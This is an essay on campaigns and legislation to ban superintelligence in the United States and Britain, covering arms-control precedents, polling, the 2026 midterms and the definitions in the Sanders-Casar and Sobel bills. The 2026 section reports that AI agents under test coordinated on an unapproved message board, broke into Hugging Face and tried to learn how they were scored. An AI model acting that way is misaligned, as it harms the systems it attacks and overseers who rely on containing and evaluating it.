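In the early 1980s hundreds of thousands of people marched in Western Europe against NATO's plan to install new American missiles. NATO began installing them anyway in 1983. Some historians credit the marchers with making disarmament popular, while others think the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty because the missiles had arrived. Gorbachev's wish to reduce military spending would have mattered in either case. The treaty followed the protests, but they can't be shown to have caused it.

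The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile one. In their view, the tests together gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied the accusation and complained about American launchers in Romania. American officials also disliked that the treaty left China free to build such missiles in large numbers. The United States withdrew in August 2019, 31 years after the treaty took effect.

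Inspectors might not have detected the Russian missile, because they could visit only declared sites. But the treaty removed a whole class of weapon from both arsenals for decades, and neither of the other two halts achieved as much.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

In each case, the parties that kept their word could manage without what they gave up. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where people had stronger incentives to pursue a technology but held back. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three examples. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments. Several countries have restricted or abandoned nuclear power, and the group's *Incentivized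 technologies not pursued* estimates that 1,000 to 10,000 more people die each year as a result. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies did not speed up vaccine trials by deliberately infecting volunteers, although a faster vaccine would have saved many thousands of lives.

The group thinks social norms played a large part in these halts, especially where regulators could enforce them. Regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so refusal is the safer choice for them. These examples make it hard to argue that people always build whatever is valuable.

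These earlier halts are less encouraging about AI. Most of the benefits of the halted work would have gone to the public, so it isn't clear that any company or government turned down a fortune, but AI companies expect to keep a good part of what their products earn. Norms also seem to work best on a young field. Scientists avoided research on cooling the planet until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI already has a vast literature and many people with careers in it.

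AI Impacts raises the further difficulty that a ban on superintelligence may be able to tolerate very little failure. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that prevents most stations from being built prevents most of the harm. But if a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a ban that stopped nine projects out of ten might achieve very little. Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but by that standard it would count as a failure because of one enormous violation.

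The number of parties an AI ban needs depends on what it forbids. Few companies can afford frontier training, so a ban on it would at first be closer to the missile treaty. It would become more like the biological weapons case as more people became able to build the forbidden models. A ban that also covered open-weight models would have to apply to far more people from the start.

| Condition | Gene splicing | Biological weapons | Intermediate-range missiles | Does frontier AI resemble the case? |
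|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small field with a common funder | 188 member states today | Two states, with China outside | Close to missiles while training is expensive. Like gene splicing in its few leading groups, but they have no common funder |
| Visibility | Low to outsiders, higher to colleagues | Low, since a weapons site can pass as a vaccine plant | High for missiles, bases and flight tests | Large data centres are visible, as missile bases are. What the chips are computing is as easy to hide as the purpose of a biology laboratory |
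| Value forgone | Seven months of some experiments | Little for the United States, more in Soviet eyes | One class of missile among many weapons | No. The possible profits and military advantages are far larger than in any of the three |
| Verification | None during the halt, grant conditions afterwards | None | Witnessed destruction, short-notice visits and guards at factory gates until 2001 | Inspection of AI chips could resemble the missile treaty, but software is easier to copy and hide than a missile |

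## The public campaign, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to go at least six months without training anything more powerful. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign. Elon Musk did, and started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In 1974, by contrast, biologists stopped two kinds of experiment after eleven of their colleagues, including leaders of their field, asked them to in a letter.

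Campaigners have since turned from the laboratories to voters and legislators, and many of them now want a prohibition instead of a pause.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The one-sentence statement requires scientific agreement on safety and strong public support before the prohibition is lifted, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition is met.

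The statement is easy to sign because it is so short. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it. Other signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The list passed 15,000 names on the first day. By the end of the month it had almost 65,000, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

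The signatories don't all want the same thing. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that there was no need to pursue superintelligence. Russell could support building one if scientists learned to control it, and Fry presumably could not, so they might disagree about legislation. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, whether through misalignment or malicious use, so he regards research as part of the solution, unlike the donor who would pay only for a campaign.

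The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95% would include people with no opinion and people who want stricter rules for chatbots but have never thought about superintelligence. The relevant figure is 64%, which is high, though it comes from an organisation that launched a campaign on the subject that day.

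### One legislator at a time

ControlAI, a London non-profit, lobbies legislators directly. Its staff write to members of parliament they have never met, ask for a meeting, explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and ask the member to sign a public statement. Much of what is known about the results comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment that favours the campaign. Its two authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare this conflict of interest.

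The British campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three full-time advisers. By May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from the two houses at Westminster and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Nearly half of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Emails from the public were much less effective. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

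This is fast work for a small team, but the British statement doesn't call for a ban. It declares that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, then calls on the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A member could sign it and vote against a ban without contradiction. About 46 of the signatories sit in the House of Commons, where they make up only 7% of members.

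As lgonza points out, a successful British campaign can do far better than that. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began the Big Ask, a campaign for a law to cut carbon emissions. It persuaded 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, to sign a motion, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. But the Big Ask had well over a hundred staff and about 200,000 letter-writers, and most people had already heard of climate change. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

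In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held several hearings on superintelligence. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports more than 30 supporters among Canadian lawmakers, and the organisation has begun campaigning there for an outright prohibition. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, with little more than one full-time employee.

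ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The usual definition describes a system's ability at cognitive tasks rather than its power in the world. A legislator who accepts ControlAI's definition has less reason to ask whether such a system would be dangerous, because the danger is already part of the definition.

### A book, protests and an argument about control

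MIRI, which once hoped to build a Friendly AI itself, now tries to persuade the public that nobody should build a superintelligence. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would have goals its makers didn't choose, and would kill everyone while pursuing them. The book became a New York Times bestseller.

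PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, organises volunteers and street protests. In June 2025 its members held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, where they accused the company of breaking its promises about safety testing. The Future of Life Institute has more money, and in February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI safety rules.

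If the book is right that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, there is little reason to worry about misuse, because nobody would survive to exploit it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who works with ControlAI, took the same view in PoliticsHome, writing that a superintelligence built by today's methods "would not be a weapon a country could possess and wield". The campaign can therefore tell governments that they have nothing to gain from winning the race. But this holds only while alignment remains unsolved. A government that believed its scientists had solved alignment would want a superintelligence, for the reason that commenters gave dripgrind in 2011.

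### What the events of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, took up the phrase in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) and argued that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

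In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to the danger that month. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

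Warnings from AI company employees help the campaign because nobody can dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thought an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current course.

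The effects of the two events are harder to determine. ControlAI had its 125 British signatures two months before the break-in. Sanders had demanded a pause on advanced AI before 3 September, when he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The events probably gave existing campaigns a larger audience and a concrete example.

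The example also supports more modest remedies. A reader might reasonably conclude from the break-in that OpenAI should contain its agents better. California took a similar view in November, when it sued the company over inadequate safeguards.

### The case against a ban, and the people making it

Some critics think the danger is too speculative to justify a prohibition. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed as nonsense the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. In their view, policies that keep powerful AI in few hands make society more fragile, since fewer people can study the technology and build defences.

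The argument about slow adoption works well for offices and hospitals, but it is less reassuring about agents that break into another company's computers, because they don't have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Still, agents that try to find out how a test is scored are far from a machine that tries to rule the world, and the break-in doesn't establish that one leads to the other. The point about fragility matters more for anyone worried about misuse, because a ban needs an authority that decides who may use large amounts of compute, and that authority could abuse its position.

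The White House has been a more immediate obstacle than the critics. Cappelletti reports that President Trump resisted calls for more oversight even from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk, although what they sought fell far short of a ban. In Britain, ministers said in December 2025 that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. Government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI had chosen to focus on backbenchers, who are easier to meet but seldom decide what becomes law.

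American companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $250 million figure common in headlines includes money from the cryptocurrency industry.

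Most of the AI money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two networks disagreed about how to regulate an industry that both expect to continue, so neither was an obvious choice for voters who wanted superintelligence banned.

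### How much do voters care?

American polls show broad unease about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 people by the AP-NORC Center. In it, 64% of adults, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

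The results look different when pollsters ask people to weigh AI against other concerns. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in an October AP-NORC survey counted AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote. Respondents could choose any number of issues, and more than twice as many chose the economy. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), conducted in April, only 6% of senior congressional staff included AI or data centres when asked to guess voters' top three issues.

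| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Should superintelligence wait until scientists agree that it is safe? | 64% yes |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI developing too quickly? | 64% yes |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Do you support independent safety standards even if they slow AI? | 86% yes |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Is AI among the most important issues for your vote? | 35% yes (economy 85%, health care 69%) |
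| Punchbowl News, April 2026 | Congressional staff: is AI or data centres among voters' top three issues? | 6% yes (cost of living 93%) |

Only the first of these polls asked about superintelligence. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs or electricity bills, and we can only guess how many of them would support prison sentences for training a model.

Still, 35% is a lot of people. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, as many as wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue, so a party that took up the cause would not first have to overcome the other's advantage. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21%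 trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

A legislature can act on an issue that few voters put first. Climate change was not most British voters' main concern in 2008, yet the Climate Change Act passed with hardly any opposition because the main parties were competing to look green. When voters pay little attention, legislators can do what organised interests want, whichever side those interests are on. This puts campaigners for a ban at a disadvantage because the industry has more money and better access to ministers. Their best hope is to make AI matter more to voters, which is why Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

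### The midterms of November 2026

The first large test of AI money in an election was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

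Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The election results on 3 November supported him. Groups linked to Leading the Future had spent over $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

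Public First overstated the result when it called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats took control of Congress in an election about prices and an unpopular president, and many Republicans would have lost whether or not AI companies had supported them. Public First's own spending also did poorly. It spent $960,000 in a primary to help an Alabama Republican who lost in November, although it was on the winning side in a Colorado House race.

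The votes on data centres are better evidence of hostility to AI because no candidate's party was on the ballot. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of adults opposed having an AI data centre in their community. But people can object to a data centre's noise and electricity use without fearing that AI will kill them. A company that loses a local vote can also build somewhere else, so these victories may move AI development without slowing it much. The votes still show campaigners where voters' anger is strongest, and a ban that worked by limiting compute would have natural allies in people who don't want data centres nearby.

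The election may matter most for making legislators less afraid of the industry's money. The AI super PACs copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that gained influence by spending huge sums against its opponents in 2024. In 2026 about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that this has weakened its hold over Congress. If the AI super PACs have been weakened too, members now risk less by voting to restrict the industry. They would then have less reason to oppose a ban, but no new reason to support one.

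The new Congress will sit in January 2027. Before the election, Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, named the cost of living and oversight of the Trump administration among his party's top priorities. Trump remains president until January 2029, and he can block any bill that doesn't have two-thirds support in both houses.

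## Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed making it a crime to build a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. Alex Sobel introduced a British bill on 8 September. The law must define superintelligence clearly before a court can send someone to prison for building one, although a petition can leave the term loosely defined.

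### The American bill

The act would permanently ban developing or deploying a superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

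The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution by the government. Abroad, the United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence and use export controls to hinder its development.

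The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. The act's ban is unconditional, unlike those pledges and the prohibition in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. A superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal until Congress changed the law.

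A permanent ban suits people who distrust research on Friendly AI, because it doesn't depend on that research succeeding. Some of the bill's supporters seem to want something less permanent. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". The Google DeepMind engineer who feared catastrophe called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

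### Match, exceed or surpass

The sponsors have described the systems they want to ban in several ways. Their press release of 3 September mentioned systems that "surpass human intelligence". The summary they published with it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, according to Stan, the text covered only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

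The change from "match or exceed" to "beat" matters because the summary's wording would ban an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that equalled people but surpassed them at nothing. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios. If he was right, the summary's wording would have made Astra illegal.

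A prosecutor might apply the summary's wording to current models, which can solve long-open mathematical problems and finish a day's programming work. Mathematics and software are each large fields with many kinds of task. The prosecutor could add translation and law examinations, and argue that this was already a broad range. The defence would point to weaknesses, such as the impractical biology plans that Anthropic's testers got from its models. But the summary doesn't require a system to be good at everything, so these weaknesses might not help the defence.

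The later wording is narrower but has two problems. "Most" tasks means more than half of some list, and nobody has written that list. AI will score better on a list that counts every kind of mathematical proof separately than on one that counts mathematics once. The wording also doesn't specify which humans to compare AI with. A model that writes better legal briefs than the average adult may write worse ones than a good barrister. The usual definition of superintelligence avoids this second problem by comparing AI with the best humans, and Congress could do the same.

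The act also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, since a machine could compose better symphonies than any human without endangering anyone. It is also much harder to test, because inspectors can't let a system try to overthrow humanity. They would have to infer the ability from smaller experiments, and a model that recognised the experiment might behave differently.

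Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Some existing models probably qualify. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and language models can deceive people. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

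American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so the objection has legal force. The sponsors could answer it by having the department publish tests, with pass marks, before anyone faced prosecution. They could also say that they mean to ban some existing systems. They can't easily cite today's models as proof of the danger while assuring users that the ban concerns only future ones.

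Calling a system a superintelligence won't settle whether the ban applies to it. In the week the sponsors unveiled their bill, Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

### Counting operations instead

The bill's pause avoids most of these difficulties by using a training threshold. Whether a training run reaches 10²⁵ operations is a matter of arithmetic:

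operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Ten thousand of them would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A company can calculate this before it starts training, and an inspector can check the result against chip purchases and electricity use. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, and by then a banned system may already exist.

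But the compute used in training isn't what makes a model dangerous. GPT-4 probably passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, and few people now think that it threatens humanity. Better algorithms and distillation reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold that catches many harmless systems at first may miss dangerous ones later. A department could lower the threshold over time, but it would then have to watch more and more people.

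It is more sensible to use the number to decide which models to examine. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) describes a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that takes this approach. The bill defines an advanced system by its training and would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test such systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers who didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Sanders-Casar bill also combines the two kinds of definition, but it would pause work on every system above the threshold before anyone had tested it.

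### Sobel's bill in Britain

Before Sobel's bill, a peer had asked the government in a House of Lords debate in January to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil, and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel's bill would write the domestic ban into law and commit the government to championing the international one.

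The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI wrote, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, so a system that solved every problem in mathematics would be legal if it posed no such threat.

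This describes the danger better than a count of tasks does, but the text doesn't make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. If one is enough, an agent that hacks well enough to evade the intelligence services might already qualify. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past a company's defences, but a prosecutor would need evidence that they could get past a state's.

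The bill relies more heavily on four skills it calls precursors: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Anyone who recklessly risked developing a superintelligence would commit a crime, and the court would presume a substantial risk if their work had materially improved one of these skills. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had failed to consider the risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would not have. New frontier models usually hack better than their predecessors, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would need legal advice for each release.

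The British bill's penalties are harsher than the American ones for individuals, who could go to prison for life, but milder for companies. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if it carried on, but the bill would not dissolve it. The court would order the model's weights, training data and code to be destroyed. Designated suppliers of compute would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, what for.

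The bill would also make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, which it defines as AI systems doing a substantial part of the work with material autonomy. This could include safety research. The experiment described earlier, in which AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, involved activities the bill lists, such as designing and testing training methods. Researchers could keep such a project legal by having a person approve its aims and methods before each important stage, but that would slow it down. The bill would therefore stop some alignment research along with the development of superintelligence, whether or not its supporters share the donor's worry about misuse.

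The draft also attaches the penalty for ignoring the required precautions to the wrong subsection. That subsection is about reviewing a government document and comes two subsections before the one that creates the offence. Parliament's lawyers could correct this quickly if the government adopted the bill.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask him to ban superintelligence. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed the letter. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing".

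The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Its answer reflected its wider policy, which a minister had set out in the Lords in July. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's argument that AI could bring significant advances in science, productivity and living standards if people adopted it securely. The government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill and relied on its AI Security Institute to understand what models could do. The institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but such a finding doesn't prohibit anyone from building the next one.

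### Stopping the buildings

In March, Sanders had targeted data centres instead, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S.4214, in the Senate. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including any site that developed or ran AI models at scale and sites above 20 megawatts with very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted to buy time for strong federal rules.

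Construction sites are much easier to find than forbidden abilities, and officials can halt construction without defining superintelligence. But the bill leaves existing data centres running. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 of them and complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in three weeks. The largest existing sites are far bigger. The moratorium would slow the growth of compute, but a company that found good enough algorithms could still build a superintelligence with the chips it had.

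Congress also could not end the moratorium just by passing a safety law. It would first have to provide for federal approval of AI products, prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres would have to create union jobs without raising anyone's electricity bill or worsening climate change. These conditions give many people a reason to support the bill, but someone who cares only about extinction would also be asking Congress to settle broad questions of economic policy before the moratorium could end.

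The bill is stricter than the later ban in one respect, because it would forbid exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, currently almost all of them. That would deny American chips to allies as well as rivals, and encourage both to buy from China or develop their own.

| | What the rule measures | When an inspector could apply it | Would it affect today's AI? |
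|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September | Matching or exceeding people across a broad range of tasks | After training | Probably |
| Sanders-Casar text, 23 September | Beating people in most domains or tasks | After training | Arguable, depending on the people and the tasks |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more | Before training | Yes, it would stop work on new frontier models |
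| Sobel's bill | Ability to defeat the authorities and damage national security | After training, though precursor skills give some warning | Probably not as superintelligence, but developers could still break the rules on precursors |
| S.4214 | Use, power supply and equipment of a site | Before construction | Existing sites could run but not expand |

### What a ban would cost

The British minister's argument about science and living standards is the main economic case against a ban. The Extropy Institute made the medical version, about delayed cures, in 2000. Casar replied that his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". His reply is partly right, because AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took well under a hundredth of the compute at which the pause begins. But the pause would hold back new general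 models that could help with many kinds of research, and the permanent ban would prevent any discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

Suppose the next models would permanently raise American output by 1% and the pause delayed them by a year. With output at about $30 trillion a year, the delay would cost about $300 billion. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion. By this rough calculation, the pause would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 1 in 15,000.

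Medicine could change this sum considerably. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. If the pause also delayed for a year a treatment that would have saved half of them, it would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 1,000 to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger does, might readily accept either figure, while someone who considers the danger imaginary will think any pause wasteful. The argument therefore depends much more on how large the risk is and whether a ban would reduce it than on the value of the lost growth.

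The bill ties the length of the pause to hiring. The Department of Homeland Security opened just over three months after its founding law in 2002, but Congress had assembled it largely from existing agencies. An AI department would need to hire engineers whom AI companies pay very well. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

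### Rivals who carry on

If the United States alone stopped, companies in China and elsewhere could continue. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders replied that Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev.

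The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports his bill. Reagan and Gorbachev destroyed their missiles together, under inspection, whereas the bill would stop American developers at once and have officials look for partners afterwards. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries is a closer precedent, though he could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

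The findings in S.4214 have the same problem. They cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of slowing down, but Sanders's bills omit the condition both men set. Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei likewise made his support depend on other countries.

His supporters have a better answer if nobody can control a superintelligence, because a rival would then gain nothing by building one. But an American ban would not protect Americans from a foreign superintelligence that escaped control. A ban in one country could still help by removing several of the strongest competitors and giving the others less reason to hurry. It would help much less if the rivals were close behind, or if they hired the researchers American companies no longer needed.

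### A regulator with too much power

A department that reads every company's plans, grants charters and decides which models to destroy would have great power over the most valuable technology in the country. Because the department would have cabinet rank, the president could presumably fire its head at will. A president could use the department to favour friendly companies or punish critical ones. An independent commission with members from both parties would be harder to capture, though slower.

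The scope of the ban matters as much as the regulator to anyone worried about misuse. The American summary forbids superintelligence to any "person or entity", and American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law excludes the government. Congress should explicitly name the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, since a ban that let them continue would give them a monopoly. ControlAI took more care over this in Sobel's bill, whose prohibitions bind the Crown and so apply to the British government too.

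Sobel's bill also limits what ministers may do with their new powers. They could use the information from compute suppliers only to carry out or enforce the act. They would need a vote in Parliament to add precursor skills to the list. Before prescribing precautions for developers, they would have to publish their reasons for thinking the rules would work and went no further than necessary. They would then have to review that assessment at least every six months. A determined government with a majority could get round most of these safeguards, but it would have to do some of it in public.

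### Prospects

Neither American bill is likely to pass soon. In early September, Forkast (2026) noted that the superintelligence ban had no cosponsors and called it more a "legislative marker" than a near-term threat to AI companies. The ban still had no bill number when its sponsors unveiled the text, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". S.4214 had no cosponsors in April and was before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026).

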